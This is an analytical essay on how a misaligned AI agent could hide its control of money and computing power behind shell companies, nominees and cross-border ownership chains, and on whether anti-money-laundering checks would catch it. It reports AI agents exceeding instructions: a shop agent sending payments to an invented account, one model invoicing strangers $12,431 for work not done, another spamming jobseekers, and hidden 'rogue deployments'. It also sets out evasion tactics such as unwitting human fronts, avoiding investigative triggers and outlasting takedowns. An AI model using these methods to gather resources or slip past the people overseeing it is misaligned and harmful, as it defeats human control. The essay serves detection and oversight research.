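# How a misaligned AI could quietly accumulate resources through corporate structures

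## Shell companies and the checks on who owns them

A shell company is a registered company with little or no business of its own, which people use to hold assets or pass on money. Most shell companies are lawful, but criminals also use them because a company can hold a bank account in its own name while the person who controls it stays out of the records. AI systems can now write emails, fill in forms and make payments, so an AI might one day control such a company. Could it hold and grow wealth this way unnoticed, and would the methods that catch human money launderers catch it?

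A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It can do so without malice. For example, a system trained to raise a sales figure may learn to value the figure itself and keep raising it by means the sales department would not approve. The most relevant systems here are AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails or making payments over many steps with little supervision.

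### Why an AI might want money

The usual argument that an AI with odd goals would seek money is called instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Steve Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot. It needs computing resources to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting more of both. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists examples of what unintended power-seeking might look like, including acquiring money and computing resources, impersonating humans, and causing humans to do things. The last two would be useful to anyone forming a company.

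Philosophers have since questioned whether AIs will pursue resources just because resources are useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) grants, for the sake of argument, that resources would raise the chance of achieving most goals. It argues that agents still won't necessarily pursue them, since agents have several goals at once and are not always willing to sacrifice the rest to one. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to do. He found biases towards certain kinds of choice, such as those that leave less to chance, but these are much weaker than a drive to get rich. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) questions whether a highly capable AI must be an agent with goals at all. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats the thesis as true only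 of some systems in some circumstances, which researchers would have to identify.

Two experiments from 2026 did some of that checking. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave leading models system administration tasks and had another model judge whether they grabbed power while doing them. The judge flagged 1.82% of tasks, and 40 cases were still considered genuine after calibration. When the experimenters explicitly told one model to seek power, the judge readily detected it, so the low rate is probably not due to the judge missing cases. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether models would break an instruction when doing so was more useful than following it. They ran ten models over 1,680 samples, varied conditions such as monitoring and whether an honest route was available, and scored the final state of the computer. Most of the models broke the instruction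 rarely but systematically. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three tasks accounted for 84.9%.

Neither experiment tested whether a model would accumulate wealth over months, which is very different from doing low-stakes computer chores. Still, a behaviour that occurs in 1–2% of tasks would occur often among agents that carry out millions of them. I don't think this evidence shows that instrumental convergence is a law of nature, but it is a reason to ask what would happen if an AI system did start to accumulate resources.

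### What a company gives its controller

A misaligned AI, like other software, ordinarily cannot own anything or sign a contract for itself, but a company can do both. Under the *General Corporation Law* of the US state of Delaware, every corporation may own property anywhere, make contracts, borrow and lend, and sue in its own name. It lasts indefinitely unless its founding document sets a limit. It may also form and manage other companies, and hold and vote their shares. Companies can be bank customers too. When a company rents servers, the supplier's contract is with the company, and the paperwork need not name whoever decided to rent them.

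The terms used in ownership checks come largely from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the global standard against money laundering. Its central term is the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls a company, as distinct from whoever holds the shares on paper. Countries may set a shareholding threshold of at most 25% above which someone counts as a beneficial owner, but people who control the company by other means also count. Under FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023), only a natural person can be a beneficial owner. If a bank can find none, it records the most senior manager in that role. An AI that controlled a company therefore could not be recorded as its beneficial owner, and a bank that followed the rules exactly would still record a human name.

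A nominee is a person who appears in the records as owner or director but acts for someone else. Many are innocent, such as a director whom a group of shareholders appoints to look after their interests. Less innocent arrangements use people who sell their signature and know nothing about the company, or informal nominees such as relatives, friends or people short of money. Company service providers form companies for clients and supply addresses, directors or filings. They range from one person with a website to firms that administer tens of thousands of companies.

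*Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), by FATF and the Egmont Group (a network of the government units that receive reports from banks), examines 106 cases of hidden ownership. Shell companies were a key feature, nominees appeared in a large majority of cases, and most cases involved professional intermediaries such as lawyers or company service providers. About half of those intermediaries appeared to be complicit, while the rest had been careless or had not known what they were part of. An AI might therefore be able to use an inattentive lawyer instead of having to find a corrupt one.

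*The Puppet Masters* (van der Does de Willebois, Halter et al., 2011), a review of some 150 cases of large-scale corruption for the World Bank and the United Nations, found that roughly one in seven misused a company with a real business. Such a front company can mix dirty money with honest takings. It also gives investigators more to work with, including staff to interview, suppliers, a website, and accounts to compare with the rest of the industry, whereas a shell company may have none of these.

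### Four companies in three countries

A hypothetical example shows why ownership is hard to trace. Alder Ltd, in country X, rents computing power and has a bank account there. Birch Ltd, in country Y, owns Alder. Cedar Ltd, also in Y, owns Birch, and Dogwood Ltd, in country Z, owns Cedar. A service provider in Z formed Dogwood for a client who wrote by email, and found a nominee, Ms Lind, to hold its shares. Ms Lind is also the director of all four companies, but the client controls them.

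| Who keeps the record | What is in it | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Register in X | Alder's address, Ms Lind as director, perhaps Birch as shareholder | Who owns Birch; what Alder does with its money |
| Register in Y | Birch and Cedar, Ms Lind as director, perhaps Dogwood as shareholder | Who owns Dogwood; Alder's bank account |
| Register in Z | Dogwood, with Ms Lind as director and perhaps as shareholder | That she acts for someone else |
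| Service provider in Z | The client's identity document, emails and fees | Alder's payments and customers |
| Bank in X | Alder's payments, and a form naming Ms Lind as beneficial owner | The client; accounts at other banks |

Someone who compared the three registers could trace the chain as far as Ms Lind but no further. Tracing it past her requires the service provider's file, and connecting that file to any money requires the bank's. If the client came through another provider, the service provider's file may contain only a certificate in which the other provider promises to produce the client's details on request.

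Much of the difficulty in tracing owners arises because the structures cross borders. FATF gives a similar example, with the company, the firm that formed it, its nominee director and its corporate owner each in a different country, and warns that such structures fall into gaps between national supervisors. No single authority can compel evidence from everyone involved. Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues describe investigators who go through the proper channels to learn who owns a foreign company and find that its shareholders are two more companies in two more countries.

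If the client's emails came from an AI agent, almost nothing in the table would have to change except the identity document, which would have to belong to a human accomplice, a hired stranger, or a victim of identity theft. An investigator who reached that person could question them, but they might not know who had been giving the orders. In a human scheme, there is at least a human owner at the end of the chain, usually one who wants to spend the money.

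### Laundering and the controls against it

Money laundering is the processing of criminal proceeds to disguise where they came from. *Money Laundering*, an overview by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), divides it into three stages. Placement moves the money away from the crime, for instance by paying drug cash into bank accounts. Layering disguises the trail by passing money or ownership through several companies or accounts. Integration returns the money to the criminal in a form that looks like ordinary wealth. These stages can overlap in practice. In one UNODC example, helpers deposit drug cash in small amounts and then send it to a shell company as payment for services, which combines placement and layering. UNODC estimates that 2 to 5% of world GDP is laundered each year, but says the total is hard to measure because laundering is done in secret.

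An AI might need very little of the laundering process. Laundering requires a predicate offence, the crime that produced the money, and an AI that earned its income by selling software or trading shares might not have committed one. It would have no cash to place. It would need to hide who controls the money, and could do so with the same chains of companies that launderers use for layering. Terrorist financing may be a closer parallel, because that money can also come from honest business or charity, and the problem is its intended use. Hiding control can still involve an offence, because someone may have to make a false declaration of ownership.

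The first control is customer due diligence, the checks a bank or other regulated firm must make on who its customer is and what the money is for. The firm must identify the beneficial owner and take reasonable steps to verify the identification. *Guidance on Obtaining and Retaining Beneficial Ownership*, from the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, supports looking behind the named account holder because a nominal holder can conceal the true one.

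After the account opens, the firm must keep monitoring it. A US bank that suspects, or has reason to suspect, that a customer is using shell companies to launder money must file a confidential suspicious activity report with the authorities. FinCEN's *Potential Money Laundering Risks Related to Shell Companies* (2006) lists warning signs that recurred in these reports, including payments with no stated purpose, goods that do not fit the company's profile, trading partners at the same address, and far more traffic than the customer had forecast. These signs would be just as suspicious if an AI were running the account. An AI would be harder to detect if it ran an unremarkable, plausible business whose payments all made sense.

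The reports go to a financial intelligence unit, a government office that analyses them and passes leads to investigators. In the United States this is FinCEN. Some countries also require reports on every payment above a certain size or across a border, whether or not anyone finds it suspicious, and FATF and Egmont Group found these instrumental in spotting irregular activity. These reports seem to me more promising for catching an AI, because they do not depend on a banker's idea of what a criminal looks like. Professional intermediaries have contributed less. In the 106 cases, only four of them had identified and reported suspicious activity as the standards require.

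Beneficial ownership registers are meant to save investigators from having to trace ownership through a chain of companies. An ordinary company register lists basic facts such as the name, address and directors, while a beneficial ownership register also identifies the people who ultimately own or control the company. Since tightening its standard in 2022, FATF has required countries to combine several sources of ownership information, including a register or an equivalent. FATF acknowledged in its 2023 guidance that many company registries store the information they receive without checking it, and that only 9% of the countries assessed had met its test of effectiveness in preventing the misuse of companies.

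Even with better registers, a shell company would not be suspicious in itself. Businesses use shell companies to carry out mergers, give a joint venture a neutral home, hold shares or patents, and pass on family property. FinCEN told banks in the same advisory that it did not want them to turn such customers away. The United States alone had about 8.9 million corporations and 3.8 million limited liability companies in 2004, and nobody can investigate them all. An investigation needs a trigger, a first event or signal that draws attention to a particular company, and an AI with its own companies would have to avoid giving one.

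## How an AI could build up resources through companies

Researchers described self-funding AI before any agent could seriously attempt to fund itself. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defined a threshold that includes making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and using it to obtain more computing power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds installing copies on new systems and adapting to security measures. Computing power is an especially basic need because, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write in *How to Count AIs*, an AI cannot run without it.

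An AI that worked through companies would go through five stages, not necessarily in this order: getting control of some funds, earning income, obtaining a legal identity, turning money into computing power, and surviving the loss of any one account or company. This is still hypothetical. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about how to detect AI systems outside human control. They had to reason from what such a system would need, because nobody had confirmed a real case.

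### The five stages

An AI could gain control of funds more easily than ownership of them. A user might give an agent a card, a budget or a trading account for a legitimate task. Bollinger and colleagues imagine an escaped agent that fills cryptocurrency accounts with bug bounties, which software firms pay for reports of security flaws. In both cases a human supplies the money, perhaps without knowing its purpose, and the payer has a record of it. A cryptocurrency payment usually also appears on a public ledger, though without a name.

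An AI could earn income from freelance work, publishing or trading. This stage requires no humans except customers, and satisfied customers have no reason to report anything. It leaves ordinary commercial traces, such as invoices, emails, tax returns and accounts on freelance platforms. These show that someone did the work, but may not show who it was or whether it was a person or an AI.

Obtaining a legal identity without a human is much harder. A new US company needs a tax number, the employer identification number (EIN), before it can open a bank account. *Responsible parties and nominees*, guidance from the US tax authority (the IRS), requires the applicant to name a person who controls the company and manages its funds. The company must report any change of this person within 60 days, and a nominee with little or no control over the assets cannot apply. *EIN Kleine Komplikation*, a note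 from the law firm Nossaman, explains that the IRS wants to prevent fraud and reduce the number of "zombie entities" with no live person to contact.

The bank must then also identify at least one individual. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) restates the US rule that a company must name one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct it, plus each individual, "if any", who owns 25% or more. The bank collects their names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers or equivalents.

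Software can already do most of the paperwork around those names. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announced that customers of the financial technology firm Meow could have an agent form a company and open its bank account in one conversation. By default, the agent cannot move money on its own. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* lists transfer limits, two-factor authentication and approval steps among the safeguards. In Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, the developer of an agent called Manfred claims that the agent formed its own corporation. Posts under the agent's name mention an EIN and an insured bank account. If the corporation does have an EIN, the IRS's rule means that a person's name and taxpayer number should be on the application. This stage leaves the clearest trail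 of the five, with an entry in a company register, a tax application and a bank file.

Buying computing power takes less paperwork. An agent that rents its model over the internet can run from a laptop. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent might produce 5 million tokens (word fragments) a day, for around $75. The buyer needs an account and a means of payment, and needs a human only if the seller insists on identifying one. The seller will have billing and usage records. A small number of cloud providers run the strongest models, so Bollinger's interviewees considered traffic to those providers the most reliable place to look. But legitimate software produces so much similar traffic that volume alone is weak evidence.

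In the last stage, the AI would keep spare accounts and companies in case an account is closed or a company is dissolved. FinCEN made spare accounts easier to open in February 2026, when it stopped requiring US banks to identify a company's owners again for each new account. A bank must still do so if it learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information or if its own risk procedures require a check. Extra accounts at one bank offer little protection, however, if the bank drops the customer. A second company is a new customer and needs a named person again, though one person can serve several companies. Each spare company also needs money, and the payment that funds it connects it to the others, so spreading assets to protect them would create more links for an investigator to find.

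### Four kinds of human involvement

How vulnerable such a scheme is depends heavily on the person whose name is on the forms. A knowing accomplice signs them for pay or out of conviction, aware that an AI makes the decisions. This arrangement is the easiest for the AI to set up, because the accomplice can visit a bank or answer a compliance officer's call. It is also the one investigators know best. An accomplice can steal the money, boast about the scheme, or confess after an arrest for something else.

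An unwitting front believes that the client is human, or that the business is their own. The second case is more troubling. Suppose a woman sets up a company for her AI agent to run, reads its reports carefully for a month and then stops. She is the company's owner and director, and every form she has signed is true. If the agent begins to set money aside for its own purposes, the beneficial ownership register will still be accurate, so it won't reveal the problem. Bollinger and colleagues found that people review a useful agent's work less critically over time and lose track of what it has done. They mention an agent that published an app and invented a phone number instead of asking its operators for one, and nobody noticed until they read the logs.

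An AI could also operate with no human behind it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers agents whose owners have died. On some decentralised networks, an agent can hold cryptographic keys that nobody can extract, including the person who deployed it, and pay for its computing from its earnings. Agents on one such system, Spore.fun, launch tokens to fund themselves and breed successors, and observers have documented some surviving and others dying out. However, setting up a company without a human is harder than giving an agent a wallet. Even the AI-managed company proposed in Delaware would have one member, a person or an entity, according to Fortune (2026). More mundanely, a human could form a company and then die or lose interest. The signs would then be things like unanswered letters and a director whom nobody can reach.

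Finally, an AI could divert resources inside a legitimate firm without first setting up a shell company. In an example from Bollinger and colleagues, a defence ministry authorises a logistics system to buy supplies. The system makes purchases its commanders did not intend, and its explanations satisfy them for six months. Security logs are of little use because the system has permission for everything it touches. The signs are orders concentrated on fewer suppliers, budgets that diverge from the stated strategy, and contract changes that gradually widen the system's role. Bollinger and colleagues think today's AI systems already have the capabilities this requires. If the system began paying an outside company that it controlled, the result would resemble ordinary procurement fraud, and auditors would have a supplier to investigate.

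### When an agent can pay for itself

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the economics of a self-sovereign agent, which it defines as a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and can plan, decide and act through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. Such an agent works without real-time oversight, needs no fixed sponsor, can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapts its methods to changing conditions.

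Such an agent need not be misaligned, and someone might release one deliberately. Qu and colleagues analyze only agents that keep the goals their developers gave them, such as survival or steady revenue. They expect early versions to share revenue with the developer, because that gives people a reason to build them. An investigator could trace those payments to a human, but an agent that kept all its revenue would leave no such trail. A misaligned AI would need much the same abilities, whether or not anyone intended it to have them.

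They describe four levels of independence:

- At Level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing power, and can stop the agent by closing the program or revoking its credentials.
- At Level 2 the agent holds its own funds and covers its costs. It still depends on a particular host or on an account tied to someone's identity, so whoever controls these can stop it however much money it has.
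- At Level 3 it can start copies elsewhere and pass on its keys and memory. A shutdown then ends one copy but not the lineage.
- At Level 4 it can also revise its own code and strategy, test the changes and adopt them when platforms change their rules.

Qu and colleagues mostly imagine payment in cryptocurrency, because an agent has no personal identity to show a bank. An agent can instead hold an account through a company, but this puts a human name on file.

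An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its operating cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq M + T + S + F + W$$

R is revenue, and the costs are M for running the model, T for outside tools, S for servers and storage, F for transaction fees, and W for work wasted on failures. An agent with a company would also have to pay to form it, submit its filings and keep its accounts, which the formula leaves out.

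There is little real data on whether an AI-run business could cover its costs. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Whether such a business is viable can depend on the price of the model. At $75 a day, the model would have cost $525 for the week and the business would have failed. At roughly $1 an hour, which the developer MiniMax reports for one of its models, it would have cost about $168, leaving about $32 for everything else.

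In April 2026, Qu and colleagues saw earning money as a serious obstacle, citing a 2.5% success rate on real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index benchmark. That result dates from 2025, too long ago to show what current agents can earn. The success rate also doesn't measure profit, and Qu and colleagues note the lack of comprehensive benchmarks that measure revenue and cost together.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent attempts ten small jobs a day at $30 each, and clients accept and pay for 40% of them, so it earns $120. It spends $100 a day on its work: $75 on its model, $10 on tools, $5 on servers, $2 on transaction fees and $8 on retries. Its company costs another $5 a day, which leaves $15. Setting up a second agent with its own company costs $4,000, including a cash reserve, and the first agent needs 267 days to save that much. If the agents then pool their savings,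 the third starts 133 days later, and the tenth starts a little over two years after the first.

| Jobs accepted | Revenue per day | Surplus per day | Days until second agent | Days until tenth agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $90 | –$15 | never | never |
| 40% | $120 | $15 | 267 | 754 |
| 50% | $150 | $45 | 89 | 251 |
| 60% | $180 | $75 | 53 | 151 |

At 40% acceptance, the ten agents together save $150 a day, about what two of them spend on their models. Funding $1 million a year of extra computing power would take 183 agents. Ordinary work therefore yields very little at first, even though the growth compounds.

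The slow start depends heavily on the assumed numbers, though. The surplus is a small difference between two larger numbers, so raising the acceptance rate from 40% to 60% multiplies it by five. A fall in the price of models would have a similar effect. The example also ignores tax, competition between the copies for the same jobs, and the possibility that someone closes the companies, all of which would slow or stop growth.

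Closures matter at Level 3. For a lineage to persist, new copies must start faster than others shut existing ones down:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

At 40% acceptance, each agent funds about 0.11 new agents a month, so a group of twenty adds about 2.2 a month. The group grows if banks and hosts shut down 5% of its agents each month, which is one agent, and shrinks if they shut down 15%, which is three.

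This condition compares averages, which makes survival look easier than it would be, because a small lineage can die out through bad luck. In the standard birth–death model, where copies start and stop independently at constant rates, the chance of eventual extinction is the takedown rate divided by the spawn rate, raised to the power of the initial number of copies. With a monthly takedown rate of 0.05 and a monthly spawn rate of 0.11, the chance is 45% starting from one copy and 9% starting from three.

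Real closures would also be correlated. Twenty companies with the same director could all lose their accounts on the day a bank doubts her identity. If that happened once in twenty months, the average would still be one closure a month, and that rate would meet the condition until the whole group disappeared. An investigator who finds what the companies have in common could therefore achieve more than one who closes them quickly one at a time. Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud providers and governments would make self-sovereign agents rarer without ruling them out. That seems right, but we can infer little from it about how large any one lineage could grow before someone recognized that its parts were connected.

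### Lawful income and hidden control

An AI that earned money by fixing software for customers would have to hide only its control of the money, whereas a launderer hides where money came from. Hiding control is not in itself laundering under the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime. The convention's definition, quoted in the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering's *The International AML/CFT Standards*, covers people who convert, transfer or disguise property "knowing that such property is the proceeds of crime". Under FATF's standard, reproduced in the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force's *Recommendation 3*, countries should include the widest range of predicate offences (the crimes that generate the proceeds), but the money must still come from one of them.

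Many investigations start with a crime and trace the money from there. If an AI's company earned its money through real work, there would be no victim to complain and no stolen money to trace. A bank that asked about the source of the funds would receive genuine invoices, which it could confirm with the customers.

If someone falsely declared who owned a company, a prosecutor might argue that money obtained through the deception is the proceeds of crime. But if an unwitting front really does own the company, there may be no such offence. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue could also drift into spam or fraud if these paid better. Investigators could then use their usual methods, which rely on an underlying crime. Lawful income is the hardest case for them, but it may not be the most common one.

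Some recent proposals deal with control directly. Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for a link between each action an AI takes and a human principal, and compare it to the identity checks that banks make. Payment systems do not supply this link by themselves. *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents, notes that a system can confirm a cryptographic key is valid without identifying the principal responsible for its use. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks, in which a firm asks what legal person ultimately stands behind an agent and who can pause it or revoke its authority. These are the right questions to ask about a misaligned AI, but a firm will ask them only if it knows it is dealing with an agent. It may never think to ask them about a customer that looks like a small consultancy with a human owner.

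### Would an AI bother with companies?

Theft suits an AI that needs a large sum quickly much better than one that has to go unnoticed for years. It would bring in money much faster than odd jobs at $15 a day. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that an unleashed AI could copy North Korea, which has taken billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. But a theft has a victim who looks for the money, and it is a predicate offence, so later attempts to hide the proceeds can count as money laundering.

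Lawfully earned cryptocurrency is a more serious alternative, because a wallet needs no named person. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that people overrate what a wallet achieves. It lets an agent pay automatically, but whoever runs the agent's servers or model can still switch the agent off. A wallet also doesn't enable the agent to sign a lease, employ staff or sue a supplier. An AI might manage without a company if it needed only small amounts of rented computing power, but would find it much harder if it needed buildings or a workforce.

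Banks still require a person, and in the United States this makes it difficult for an AI to open a company account with no human involved. The rule does much less to prevent the other arrangements. It requires an individual with significant responsibility for the company, but that individual can make every decision on an agent's advice. Meow's approval steps have the same limit, since they stop an agent that acts alone but not one whose owner approves everything. The requirement does give investigators someone to question.

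An AI might also do better to stay on its developer's systems, where computing power is plentiful and it needs neither income nor a company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that agents inside these firms plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments highly robust, though METR expected that to change substantially in the following months.

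An AI that could choose would probably do better to start on its developer's own computers. But the people best able to recognise the problem work for the developer, and they can shut everything down there at the same time. Companies would be more useful as a backup in case that happened, though an incomplete one if they rented their model from the same developer, who could close the account.

### Four questions to ask of human schemes

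There is no confirmed case of an AI doing this, so the best evidence comes from people who hid behind companies and were caught. Four questions help to judge whether what exposed them would also have exposed an AI.

1. What was the trigger? Investigators can often reconstruct a scheme in detail once they are looking at it. The harder part is getting them to look, and what did so might have been a bank's report, a leak, a journalist's purchase or an unrelated arrest.

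2. Did it depend on a crime behind the money? If the trail began with a theft victim or a drug seizure, an AI with lawful income would not have left it. A trigger that came from the companies themselves, such as contradictory filings, could work whatever the source of the funds.

3. Did it depend on a human weakness or conscience? People spend conspicuously, quarrel over shares and sometimes report their employers. An AI would do none of these things in the usual way, but a knowing accomplice might do all of them. An unwitting front could have a conscience and still have nothing to report.

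4. Would it survive cheap copying of companies? A method that takes an investigator six months per company fails if a replacement takes an afternoon to set up. There are some brakes on copying. According to Marcum's *IRS Revises EIN Application Process to Enhance Security and Transparency*, an accounting firm's note, the IRS issues only one EIN per responsible person per day, but that still allows 365 companies a year in one person's name. Methods that compare companies with one another are more promising, because every copy that shares a director, an address or a pattern of payments gives them more to match.

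## AI agents that have run businesses and handled money

Since 2025, researchers have let AI agents run real businesses and watched what happened to the money. They did this openly, so the experiments mostly show whether an agent could earn enough to support itself. The evidence on whether an agent would take money for its own purposes comes largely from cases in which agents went beyond their instructions.

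### An office shop and a simulated vending machine

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, had a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The experiment was called Project Vend, and the shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. According to Anthropic, Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that costs $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let customers talk it into discounts. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

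For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. An auditor who knew only that customers' money was going to an unknown account would probably suspect fraud. If AI-run companies often make honest mistakes like this, auditors will find it harder to recognise one that is deliberately diverting money.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent, Claudius, got a customer database, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius was still easy to fool. One employee convinced it that a colleague had been elected chief executive, and it was ready to agree to a contract for onions that a 1958 US law prohibits. The Wall Street Journal's newsroom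 ran its own version with $1,000. According to Futurism, that agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

By June 2026, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that humans could run the vending machine in Anthropic's office much better than AI could (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). But when about 25 journalists gave another Andon Labs agent dozens of requests at once, it lost track of orders and recorded purchases it had not made.

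Project Vend followed *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation by Andon Labs that tests whether a model can run a vending machine over a long period. Each step is simple, but models often performed worse as the steps added up. One early model concluded that someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI, according to a Japanese summary of the company's work, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026). *Vending-Bench* notes that the skills it tests are potentially dual-use, because running the machine involves acquiring capital and managing resources.

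The current version of Vending-Bench starts each model with $500 and scores it on its bank balance after a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, a research group, this version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. A good strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times the leader's average.

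The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in a November 2026 test of running a vending machine for a year. The model recognised the test, recalled details from the paper about it, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. It also placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices. Its low score may therefore understate what it could earn from real customers. A model that recognises a test might also behave more honestly in it than it would elsewhere.

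### Andon Market

A shop with rent and staff is much harder to run. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit. Luna found painters, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and chose the stock, including many candles. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them as merchandise.

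The shop lost $13,000 in its first weeks. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that it had still not made a profit when Luna dismissed an employee in August. Rent and wages are part of the reason. The full lease costs $270,000, far more than Luna had to spend, and the three employees earned $22 to $24 an hour. A misaligned AI could choose an online business that avoids both expenses, so these losses don't show that it would fail.

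Luna was also unreliable in ways unrelated to rent. Two visitors tried to buy mugs in June, but Luna was offline and the employee was not authorised to take any form of payment. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

Accounts differ on how independent Luna is. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and refers difficult matters to a human "Board". Luna acted less independently in the August dismissal. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs told it to look the policy up and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out. Another employee described his AI manager to Pirate Wires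 (2026) as "a damn near non-entity".

Luna's hiring is more relevant to concealment. Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, because it expected this to put off good candidates. That was an ordinary business reason, but a misaligned AI could recruit people who don't know they are helping it in the same way, using a job advertisement that looks like any other.

### Businesses started from scratch

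Two later experiments let agents choose what to sell. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The businesses ran for 77 hours from 30 November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists the rules, which prohibited unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

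All 15 businesses lost money, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). They made 12 sales, 11 of them Claude's, and $698 in revenue. Claude's businesses lost $203 each on average, and one that sold funeral programmes lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra won with an average loss of $89 and no sales, having calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon Labs thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. But three days is a short time for any new business, since it has to pay for advertising before most customers have heard of it.

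Bottleneck Labs gave its agents fewer rules in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. The agents spent about $360 on real-world transactions, and running the models cost about $2,800. Most of them chose to sleep most of the time.

The active agents were worse. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. The experimenters cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 jobseekers' addresses from an online forum and sent so much spam that one recipient started a public thread about it. Email providers and annoyed strangers noticed these agents within three days, long before the agents had any wealth to hide.

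### Freelance work

Finding customers currently seems to be a bigger obstacle than doing the work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often judges consider an agent's work on a freelance project at least as good as that of the professional who was paid to complete it. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best score was 2.5%, the figure that Qu and colleagues cited. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A few weeks later, the five businesses that this model ran lost money.

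In the index, the agent starts with a client and a finished brief, so completing a project doesn't show that it could make a profit. A real freelancer has to outbid competitors, pass the platform's identity checks, make the changes the client asks for, and collect the payment. If the agent succeeded on 41.3% of projects priced at $200, it would earn about $83 per attempt, before running costs and the cost of finding clients. Prices would probably also fall if thousands of agents offered the same work.

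Still, the best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, so it may soon be wrong to assume that agents can't earn a living.

### What humans supplied

In the business experiments, humans or their companies took care of nearly everything that requires a legal identity.

| Experiment | What the agent did | What humans supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Chose stock, set prices, dealt with customers | Deliveries, restocking, and a check before each purchase |
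| Andon Market | Selected staff, bought stock, set prices and hours | The lease, bank account, card and employment contracts |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Chose products, built websites, advertised | Bank accounts, cards, payment processing and web hosting |
| Bottleneck Labs' test | Chose and ran a business | A computer, $300, and tools for finance and identity |

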